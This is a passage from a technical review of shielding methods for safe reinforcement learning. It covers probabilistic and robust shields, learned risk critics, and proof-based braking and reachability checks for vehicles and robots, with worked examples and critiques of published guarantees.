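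Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. For thresholds above zero, this holds only for individual decisions, because Tempest checks each step separately. For example, if an action has a 0.1% risk and otherwise returns the agent to a completely safe state, a threshold of 0.1% allows it every time. An agent that takes this action 1,000 times has a 63% chance of failing. A user who needs to limit the risk over a whole run would have to use a risk budget or one of the shields by Heck and colleagues.

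### How large the model can be

The standard objection to shields is state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with each added feature of the environment. If the state of the small wheeled robot consisted of its seven inputs, each rounded to one of 100 levels, there would be 100⁷ (100 trillion) states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but acknowledge that real applications may need far more.

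They reply that the model needs only the features that affect safety. The target's location, for example, doesn't affect whether the robot hits a wall. Leaving out the target's distance and heading shrinks the robot's model by a factor of 10,000, to 10 billion states.

In the version of Pac-Man that Jansen and colleagues used, leaving the dots out of the model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Each dot is either present or eaten, so including it doubles the number of states, but the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. The smaller model was still too large to process at once, so they also looked only 10 steps ahead, analysed each position separately, ignored ghosts too far away to matter, and calculated the risk from each ghost independently. For the largest maze, this took about 270,000 separate checks and five and a half hours on one processor core.

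These simplifications weakened the protection. With one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its games during training, compared with 4% without a shield. With three ghosts, it won 7%, compared with 1%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the win rate was zero with or without a shield. A game ends only in a win or a capture, so the ghosts caught the shielded agent practically every time, although it scored more points than the unshielded agent before being caught.

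Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a 10-step horizon cannot keep the agent from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts independently may also have contributed. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, he can escape either ghost by running towards the other. The risk calculated for each ghost is therefore zero, and so is the combined risk, even though he has no way out.

Tempest is more limited because it lists every state individually, which makes it suitable only for small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large groups of states together.

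### Gusts that the model leaves out

Someone has to decide which features affect safety, and the proof does not check that decision. Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature as something a drone's model can omit, which is reasonable unless the weather is cold enough to weaken the battery. They add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. If the camera misses a crane, the shield checks the drone's next move against a map that doesn't include the crane.

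A wrong assumption about a feature that the model does include is just as harmful. In the grid example, the shield allows the drone to fly north from 3C because, in the model, a gust can push it no further than 4D. A real gust strong enough to carry the drone two columns east would put it in 5D, inside the building, even though the shield had applied its rules correctly.

Probabilistic shields depend on the model even more than absolute shields do, because they need correct probabilities as well as a correct list of outcomes. Suppose the model gives action B a failure probability of 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. An agent with a risk budget of 0.1 can still take B once, at twice the permitted risk. An absolute shield for the same environment would need only a model that includes failure as a possible outcome of B. For most physical systems, nobody knows these probabilities exactly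 before training begins.

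## Blocking unsafe actions when the model must be learned

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield has to rely on estimates, which the agent can get only by trying actions and counting the results. The agent therefore has to try dangerous actions before the shield can identify them, so the shield can't make those trials safe.

Suppose an agent has tried an action 100 times in some state and it failed twice. The observed risk is 2%, but the true risk may be higher. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

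√( ln(2/0.05) / (2·100) ) ≈ 0.136

so the true risk could be as high as about 0.16. A shield that allows only actions with a risk of at most 0.1 has to block this one. With the same failure rate, it would take about 290 trials to bring the upper limit below 0.1. The shield forbids the missing 190, and if somebody carries them out anyway, about four will fail.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs less data. For two failures in 100 trials, its upper limit is 0.07, so the shield could allow the action. But a model contains many unknown probabilities, and the designer has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With 1,000 probabilities, the upper limit rises to about 0.145. After 200 trials with four failures, it would fall below 0.1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would need about 830 trials.

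### A set of possible models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from Clopper–Pearson intervals. It uses a robust MDP, which is an MDP where each action has a set of possible probability distributions over next states instead of just one. The set contains every distribution that fits the intervals.

Suppose driving forward can lead to open floor, a narrow gap or a crash. The lowest achievable risk is 0 from the open floor and 0.2 from the gap.

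| Next state | Later risk | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 0.90 | [0.80, 0.95] | 0.80 |
| Narrow gap | 0.2 | 0.08 | [0.03, 0.15] | 0.14 |
| Crash | 1 | 0.02 | [0, 0.06] | 0.06 |

To find the worst case, the algorithm gives the crash as much probability as its interval allows, 0.06. It then gives the gap as much as possible, which is 0.14 because the open floor must have a probability of at least 0.80. The worst-case risk is 0.06 + 0.14·0.2 = 0.088, compared with 0.036 under the estimated probabilities.

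If the error is divided correctly, the set contains the true probabilities with at least 95% confidence. No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either specify which transitions can occur or give a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. The second option requires many samples. In a grid with 225 cells, five actions and a minimum probability of 2.5%, the method would need about 640 samples of an action that always had the same result before it could rule out a hidden outcome.

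### Guarding against the worst case

The shield extends the risk budget to the whole set. When the agent assigns budgets q(s′) to the possible next states, they must satisfy

max Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′) ≤ q

where the maximum covers every P in the set. This amounts to a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks the probabilities.

In the four-step example, action B fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the data show only that this probability lies between 0.06 and 0.15. With a limit of 0.2, taking B leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 0.059, for the next step. If the probability were known to be 0.1, the remaining budget would be about 0.111. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can no longer take B with certainty even once, but it may still take it with probability two thirds.

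Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound for the robust MDP, meaning that every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit under every model in the set. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe under every model in the set, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward. As with known probabilities, optimality holds only approximately if the shield overestimates the smallest achievable risk.

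Soundness carries over to the real environment whenever the set contains the true model. Optimality does not, because the shield also blocks policies that are safe in reality but unsafe under some other model in the set. The loss shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, but the proven bound on it is very loose. Leaving out two smaller terms, the bound on lost return, as a share of the full range of possible returns, is

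γᵀ + Tη / (κ + Tη)

Here η is the largest error in any learned transition distribution, κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety limit under every model in the set, and T can be any number of steps. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, even the best choice of T gives about 0.9, so the theorem would allow a loss of about 90% of the range even though the learned probabilities are almost exact.

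### How return grows with data

The loss was much smaller in the experiments. The researchers trained PPO on two versions of each of three tasks: managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing Pac-Man with one ghost. The safety models had between 225 and 4,950 states. The researchers sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times and compared the robust shield with one that had the true probabilities and one that treated the estimates as exact.

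With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Once a robust shield existed, it met the required safety probability, but its return was low at first. The return rose with the number of samples and came close to that of the shield built from the true probabilities. The shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned a high return from little data, but it frequently broke the limit.

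These tests are better evidence about return than about safety. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation probability of 50%. The strictest task allowed 1%, but each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% chance of a violation per episode would complete all 15 without one 46% of the time.

The first data came from a simulator that could start in any state, including dangerous ones. At 20,000 samples per action, the 225-cell grid required 22.5 million simulated transitions. Using a simulator avoids the circular problem because simulated failures are harmless, but the intervals describe the simulator rather than the real system. If the simulated gusts are weaker than real ones, more samples narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

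### Data from an existing controller

An existing controller can also supply the data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed record of such a controller's decisions and their results. The designer must also supply the list of unsafe states and the possible transitions. The algorithm builds intervals from the record, computes a shield for the worst case and trains a new policy without interacting with the environment. On four benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

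This method runs no training episodes, so nothing unsafe can happen during training. The older controller took the risks when it produced the record. An action that the controller never tried has an interval of almost [0, 1], so the shield will usually block it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The shield also ignores past risk, so it has the same weakness as the step-by-step shields for known models. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the calculation manageable.

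### Updating the shield during exploration

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent knows which transitions are possible but starts with no data about their probabilities. It counts the results of its own actions, without a separate simulator phase or previously recorded data. After every 1,000 episodes, the program recalculates the probability intervals and the shield.

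The shield normally allows an action if the risk over the next 100 steps can be kept at or below 5%. If no action passes, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. At the start it mostly uses this fallback, because without data every action looks unsafe.

A pessimistic shield can also stop the agent from learning, because it treats an untested action like one known to be dangerous. After the agent finds one acceptable route, it may never gather the data the shield needs to allow a better one. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its decisions and pick any action at random. In two of the five test environments, agents without this exception missed routes that would have earned more reward. With the exception, however, the shield does not cover every action, even late in training.

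Their default method for updating the intervals has no statistical guarantee. They also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which do have one, but these needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough. During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield with the true probabilities in most environments. The clearest benefits in the final policies came from two tasks:

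| Task | Shield | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Crossroads | Adaptive | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| Gravity well | None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Gravity well | Adaptive | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Gravity well | True probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The crossroads result depends on how far the shield looks ahead. The agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, and the more rewarding one is dangerous. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and was as unsafe as without a shield.

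Pessimism did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route because the alternatives had wider intervals. The agent never explored those alternatives, so it could not discover that some were safer.

### A backup policy and three levels of knowledge

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together. The task policy pursues reward, while the backup policy minimises the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is above the threshold for the current step, the backup policy acts instead.

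The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the overall limit. This prevents the agent in the four-step example from taking action B repeatedly, but it can be too strict. Splitting a limit of 0.1 equally gives 0.025 per step, so the agent can never take B, although taking it once would be within the limit.

The safety theorem assumes that the backup policy alone would meet the limit from the start. It concludes that the shielded agent meets the limit too, but this does not follow, because the thresholds do not count the backup policy's own risk. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and each of two steps has a threshold of 0.05:

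1. At the first step, every action fails with probability 0.09. The shield rejects the task policy's action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky.
2. At the second step, the backup policy has a harmless action. The task policy proposes one with a risk of 0.049, and the shield allows it.

The backup policy alone has a risk of 0.09, which is within the limit. The shielded agent's risk is 0.09 + 0.91·0.049, or about 0.135, which exceeds it. The conclusion would hold if the thresholds and the backup policy's initial risk added up to no more than the limit. Without this condition, the argument guarantees only that the risk is at most twice the limit.

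RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk of an action. In the exact mode, the shield calculates the risk from known probabilities, so protection begins with the first episode.

In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from its own experience. The guarantee requires a number of visits to every state-action pair proportional to

(H/ε′)²·|S|·ln(|A||S|/δ)

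Here H is the number of steps within which any excessive risk must appear, ε′ is an error allowance no larger than the step's threshold, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 100 states, five actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900 million visits to each state-action pair, ignoring any constant factor. The agent would have to make that many visits even to pairs in the most dangerous states.

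In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without estimating transition probabilities. By the theorem, the estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions on learning, but there is no guaranteed limit on violations before then.

On a set of small tasks, the learned modes met their safety requirements in almost all cases. These figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how many violations occurred earlier. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with the 2025 risk-budget shield, which likewise needs known probabilities:

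| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | Risk budget: safety | Risk budget: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media buffer | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge | 95% | 100% | 1.000 | 97.8% | 0.933 |
| Grid with bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each method fell short of the requirement on one task, by no more than the reported error. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, although the risk budget allows better policies in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that dividing a budget among all possible next states gives the agent too many choices to learn well.

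Counting visits to each state is impossible when the inputs are camera images. A version of RECREG for such inputs uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The shield simulates many futures in this network and counts the violations. Goodall and Belardinelli introduced an earlier form of this method, approximate model-based shielding, in 2023. Both methods give a weaker guarantee because it holds only if the world model is accurate enough, which it is not before training. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, RECREG earned higher returns than the earlier method and kept violations low.

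### A budget based on a learned critic

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a budget for expected discounted cost. A second network, called a critic, estimates the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate. For example, if the budget is 0.1 and the estimated cost is 0.3 for the agent's plan and 0.05 for the safest action, the shield uses the safest action 80% of the time, because 0.2·0.3 + 0.8·0.05 = 0.1 (ignoring discounting).

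The method needs no model or simulator and works with continuous movements. Its guarantee, which also appears in the 2026 conference version of *ProSh*, is that at any point in training

expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The starting budget must also be at least as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost.

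The bound is useful only if the critic is very accurate. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the permitted cost, while most of the experiments used a limit of 10. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so with a limit of 10, any error above 0.45 makes the bound too loose to rule out any policy. An untrained critic can easily be that wrong, and nobody can measure its largest error without knowing the true costs. The proof that the shield still permits the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

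ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. In two running tasks, it stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit only "after a few steps". In two navigation tasks, the average cost was below the limit, but some individual results exceeded it. Only one competing algorithm was as safe, and it usually got less reward. A safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy could protect early training, but the 2025 version leaves this to future work.

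### Judging a whole sequence of actions

An action can be safe for one step and still lead to a state where a violation can't be avoided. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) therefore judge whole sequences of actions, called options, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. In their simulated city, one option is "drive north to the next intersection". A critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete the option without a violation. At each step, it multiplies the safety of the current action by the estimated safety of the rest of the option.

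The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This discourages dangerous options but does not necessarily block them. For example, if the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to an option with a safety of 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 to an option with a safety of 0.9, both products are 0.09, so the agent will still choose the dangerous option half the time.

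The theorem shows that the critic's learning target has a unique value if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. It does not prove any limit on safety violations. The method also assumes correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and a ready-made set of options.

On a map where the environment forced the agent to repeat its previous action 30% of the time, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98% compared with a shield that evaluated single actions. A critic trained alongside the policy reduced them by 75%. On a larger map, the pretrained version had almost no violations. Ascari and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred while they collected the pretraining data, so the 98% figure may leave out some violations.

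### Protection in the first episodes

The methods differ most at the start of training:

| Method | First data | First training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Simulator | Safe up to the chosen limit, with 95% confidence, if the simulator is accurate |
| RECREG, exact | Known probabilities | Safe up to the limit, with the corrected thresholds |
| RECREG, model-based | Agent's own actions | No guarantee until every pair has enough visits |
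| RECREG, model-free | Agent's own actions | No guarantee |
| ProSh | Agent's own actions | Bound too loose to help |
| Adaptive shield | Agent's own actions | No guarantee |
| Option shield, pretrained | Earlier driving | Fewer violations, but no guaranteed limit |
| Option shield, online | Agent's own actions | No guarantee |

Better algorithms cannot close this gap without outside knowledge. For example, a machine might have two untested buttons, one harmless and one fatal. Before the first press, an agent's data are the same whichever button is fatal, so any rule for choosing one can lead it to press the fatal button on some machines. An agent that presses neither is safe but never learns which is which. To do better, it needs information from a source other than its own trial and error, such as a wiring diagram or a record of someone else's earlier press.

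## Checking a robot's or vehicle's next action against its equations of motion

For robots and vehicles, the equations of motion provide much of the knowledge that an agent lacks before its first trial. For example, engineers can use them to calculate how far a car travels while braking from 10 m/s, without risking a crash. Because the equations cover every speed and position, a shield based on them does not need the finite list of states that the earlier shields use.

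An engineer can prove a theorem about the equations of motion before training and turn it into a short test for each action. Alternatively, a program can use the equations to calculate, while the vehicle is moving, everywhere that it and the objects around it could go.

### The braking test

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. It makes a decision every T seconds, and it can either accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. Braking to a stop takes a distance of v²/(2B). If the car accelerates for one period first, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, and it still has to stop from there. Accelerating is therefore safe only if

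vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d

If a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at A = 2 m/s² for T = 0.1 s, it covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s. Braking to a stop at B = 5 m/s² then takes another 10.40 m, for a total of 11.41 m. Braking immediately takes 10 m, so if the gap is 11 m, the car may only brake.

A test that covered only the next period would let the car accelerate until the obstacle was about a metre away. The braking test intervenes much earlier because it includes the whole stopping distance.

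It also lets the car speed up again as soon as that is safe. With an 11 m gap, the car has a margin of 1 m, and full braking preserves this margin because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Accelerating for one period would use up 1.4·(0.1v + 0.01) metres of the margin, which is less than 1 m once the speed v is below about 7 m/s. The car reaches that speed after braking for 0.6 s and can then accelerate again.

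### From a theorem to a test

A car of this kind is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving theorems about such systems. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use it to state the braking test for a train that must stop before a given point. The theorem has the form

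Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Ctrl allows the train to brake at any time, or to accelerate if the test allows it. Plant contains the differential equations, which run for at most T seconds before the next decision. The star means that this cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that a train that starts in a state satisfying Init never passes the stopping point.

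The proof needs an invariant, a condition that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that the remaining distance is at least v²/(2B). It holds at the start by assumption, and both full braking and any acceleration that passes the test preserve it. It implies safety because v²/(2B) is never negative, so the remaining distance is never negative either. Since A, B and T remain symbols, one proof covers every train with positive values for them.

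Engineers write such proofs in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step. A companion tool, ModelPlex, turns the theorem into a test that software can run before every action. The test takes a few arithmetic operations and protects the train for an unlimited time.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) applied these tests to reinforcement learning and called the method Justified Speculative Control. The agent may choose only actions that pass. As with the earlier shields, the proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds from the first step of training.

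### When the motion does not fit the equations

Fulton and Platzer add a second test that compares the observed motion with the equations after every action. If a car at 10 m/s brakes fully for 0.1 s, its speed should fall to 9.5 m/s. If the car is still moving at 9.8 m/s, the road may be icy, and the theorem's value for B is wrong.

When the equations of motion no longer fit, the algorithm lets the agent take any action, because the proof no longer justifies the restrictions. This is a poor default for a car on ice, which needs to brake earlier than usual. In a variant, the agent earns reward for returning to states where the equations fit, but nothing guarantees that it stays safe on the way.

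They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another one. The agent used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Result | With the tests | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

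The tests eliminated crashes, but the safe policy was of little use as cruise control, because it fell too far behind the car ahead when it started from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows the opposite.

In another experiment, they shifted the car's relative position by two units with a probability of 5%, which the equations did not allow for. The policy trained with the tests crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. When the probability was 50%, it crashed from 41 states, and the variant that rewarded a return to familiar behaviour crashed from 34. Small departures from the equations did little harm in this simulation, although the theorem no longer applied.

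### Finding the obstacle in a camera image

The braking test needs the distance to the obstacle, but many robots have only camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called VSRL, which trains a separate neural network, the object detector, to find the positions of the objects that matter for safety. The test uses these positions. The policy network receives the whole image, so the detector can ignore objects that affect only the reward.

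Training the detector takes only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects into the background at random positions and angles to produce as many labelled images as needed. This happens before reinforcement learning starts, so the robot takes no risks.

Hunt and colleagues assume that every reported position is within a known distance of the true one. If the positions of the robot and the obstacle can each be off by 0.15 m, the gap can be off by 0.3 m, so the test subtracts 0.3 m from the measured gap. A car that measures 11.6 m may then only brake, because the true gap could be 11.3 m. (As printed, the paper's example has a sign error and describes a robot driving away from the obstacle. With the sign reversed, it is the braking test with this margin.)

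If the policy picks an unsafe action, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one and credits the result to the action that the policy picked. Hunt and colleagues explain that if the replacement were fixed, picking the unsafe action would have the same results as picking its replacement, so the agent would not learn to avoid the unsafe one. They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it.

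They compared VSRL with plain PPO on four simulated tasks. In the cleaning task, each obstacle the agent hit turned into new items to collect, so crashing could pay off. The table gives medians over at least four runs:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
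| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL took no unsafe actions and lost almost no reward. In cruise control, it earned nearly twice as much reward as the other method. Neither method learned to reach the goal or clean up well.

### A proof that rests on the detector

Hunt and colleagues are too optimistic about the detector when they call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The detector assumption must hold for every image the robot receives, and the proof does not establish that it does. One training picture was enough in the simulations because the obstacles looked the same in every frame. Real pedestrians vary more, and may be harder to detect in a dark coat at night or half hidden behind a van.

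Missing an object is worse than misjudging its position, because an error margin helps only with objects the detector reports. The detector reports an object only if it assigns that object a probability of at least 50%, and the test uses only reported objects.

Missing an obstacle in a single frame can cause a collision. Suppose the car in the example is 11 m from an obstacle and the detector misses it in one frame. The car accelerates for 0.1 s, which leaves a gap of 9.99 m and a speed of 10.2 m/s. The detector finds the obstacle in the next frame and the car brakes fully, but it now needs 10.40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

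Hunt and colleagues suggest applying tools from adversarial robustness research, which studies how small changes to an image can fool a network. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also lists verifying computer vision as future work. One difficulty is writing the specification, because "detect every pedestrian" has no precise definition in terms of pixels, whereas distance readings can be specified as ranges that a network verifier can check.

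### Learning how well the brakes work

A fixed theorem also needs a value for the braking rate. If the engineer assumes the worst brakes the train might have, the train stays safe but always leaves a large gap. The shield from Feng and colleagues starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as measurements arrive.

In one example, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Their theorem contains bounds on these numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The guaranteed braking rate is the lowest possible θ times B, minus the highest possible φ. For the car at 10 m/s, tighter bounds would have this effect:

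| | θ | Highest φ | Guaranteed braking | Gap needed to brake | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 m/s² | 14.3 m | 16.1 m |
| After measurements | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.1 | 4.65 m/s² | 10.8 m | 12.2 m |

The invariant has to be monotonic, meaning tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. One proof, written before training, then covers every set of bounds the agent might later learn.

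The published formula for this example mistakenly uses the highest θ for every command, which is cautious for acceleration but not for braking. If θ may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, a command of −2 might contribute only 1.6 m/s² of braking, but the formula assumes 2.4. It should use the lowest θ for braking commands. The mistake does not affect the train experiments, where the train can only accelerate or brake fully.

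Each measurement contains random noise, so a bound holds only with a certain probability. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². For an error probability of one in a million, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.95 m/s². The average of 25 measurements needs only 0.19 m/s², because the margin is divided by the square root of the number of measurements.

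On a track with an unknown slope, the margin also depends on distance. The engineer supplies a limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per metre, so a measurement from 20 m back needs an additional margin of 20k. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but brings in older ones from further away. The agent can learn how to weight them, because any choice of weights gives a valid bound.

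The agent must choose the weights before it sees the measured values. Otherwise it could take 100 measurements and keep the most favourable one. If each had a 1% chance of giving a false bound, the chance of at least one false bound would be 63%. For the same reason, the shield does not reuse a measurement in a later control period.

Every new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing, but the train remains safe under them. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget. When the agent trained on many different tracks, they allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most 0.1%.

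### Results with the adjustable shield

The experiments covered two train tasks, a robot crossing a river at night and an aircraft avoiding an intruder. Feng and colleagues compared their shield with a fixed one and with no shield, using three random seeds:

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adjustable shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
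| Train, irregular tracks | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular tracks | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| River crossing | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The robot never crashed under either shield, and the adjustable shield recovered most of the return lost under the fixed one. In the river task, the robot has to find a bridge using a lamp that lights only a small area. Under the fixed shield, the robot could never cross, because the shield did not use the bridge's position even after the robot had seen it. With the adjustable shield, the robot learned to walk along the bank with its lamp on until it found the bridge.

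These simulators met all the shields' assumptions, including the type and amount of measurement noise. The absence of crashes therefore shows that the software implements the theorem correctly, but it is little evidence that a real train would be safe if its sensor noise were larger than the engineer assumed.

The shield added between 2% and 14% to the training time, or at most 2.4 milliseconds per step. The greater burden is human work. The four case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial guidance, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the other five. Someone with specialist training also has to write the equations and find the invariant.

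### Calculating where everyone could go

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich develops methods that calculate the reachable sets for the situation the vehicle is in. The alternative, writing one theorem for a junction with two cyclists, a parked van and an oncoming car, is hard. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the group, Krasowski (2024) argues that verifying a driving policy in advance is infeasible because the verifier would have to cover every possible traffic situation. Checking each action during the run requires covering only the current situation.

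A check with a fail-safe manoeuvre works like this:

1. The program takes the action that the agent proposes and adds a manoeuvre that would bring the vehicle to safety afterwards, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
2. It divides the next few seconds into short intervals and computes every position the vehicle could occupy in each one.
3. It does the same for all other road users, based on limits such as their highest speed.
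4. It accepts the action if the vehicle's set never overlaps with anyone else's in the same interval and the manoeuvre ends in a state that stays safe.
5. If the action fails, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last accepted plan.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, the agent chooses to accelerate, and a pedestrian's path crosses the lane 11 m ahead. The pedestrian is 2 m from the lane and can move at up to 2 m/s, so she could be in the lane after 1 s. If the car accelerates for one period, it can no longer stop within 11 m. It also might not get past before she arrives, because a car 4 m long needs about 1.5 s to clear the crossing point. The program therefore rejects the action and the car brakes. If she were 5 m from the lane, she would need at least 2.5 s to reach it, and the program could let the car drive past.

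The car's own motion is uncertain too. If its brakes deliver between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², it stops after 9.1 to 11.1 m. The reachable set has to include this whole range, so it would extend past the 11 m gap even if the car braked immediately. With such brakes, the program would have had to slow the car down earlier.

Feng and colleagues object that checks of this kind guarantee safety only for a limited time. This applies to programs that only look for collisions in the next few seconds, but not to programs that accept a plan only if it ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a place where nobody else is allowed to drive. With such a program, the car always has a verified way to stop, even if its next action is rejected.

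### Cars, vessels and robot arms

Krasowski applies reachable sets to lane changes, city driving and vessels at sea. Vessels must avoid collisions and also follow traffic rules about who gives way, which she and her colleagues write in temporal logic. The agents usually learned at least as fast as agents that received the safety rules only through the reward. She also evaluated two general methods on hardware and reports that they ran in real time.

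Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Jakob Thumm and Althoff on robot arms that work near people. Short stopping times make this setting easier than driving. If an arm can stop in 0.2 s and a person's hand moves at no more than 2 m/s, the program needs to add only 0.4 m around the hand. If a car needs 2 s to stop, a pedestrian moving at the same speed could be anywhere within 4 m.

When the reachable sets are large, the vehicle may be unable to do anything useful. Krasowski warns that a loosely written specification may permit only trivial actions, such as standing still at a city junction. One remedy is to assume that other drivers obey traffic rules, which shrinks their reachable sets, but the guarantee then fails if someone runs a red light.

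Speed also limits precision. To save time, programs usually overestimate the reachable sets, which rules out some harmless actions.

### Learning on a real robot

Krasowski notes that researchers still train and test agents for such vehicles mainly in simulation. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, however, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a real TurtleBot 2. Their shield switched to more cautious behaviour where its approximate equations did not match the robot's actual motion.

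Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number that measures how far the robot will stay from danger if it steers as safely as possible under the worst possible disturbances. The shield keeps the robot in states where this number is high enough. Computing the numbers usually involves solving a differential equation on a grid, so state explosion limits this method too.

Lu and colleagues describe the result as safer learning with minimal human intervention. This claim is more modest than the zero violations researchers report from simulators, and probably more realistic for a physical machine whose equations of motion are only approximate.

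### When the equations themselves are uncertain

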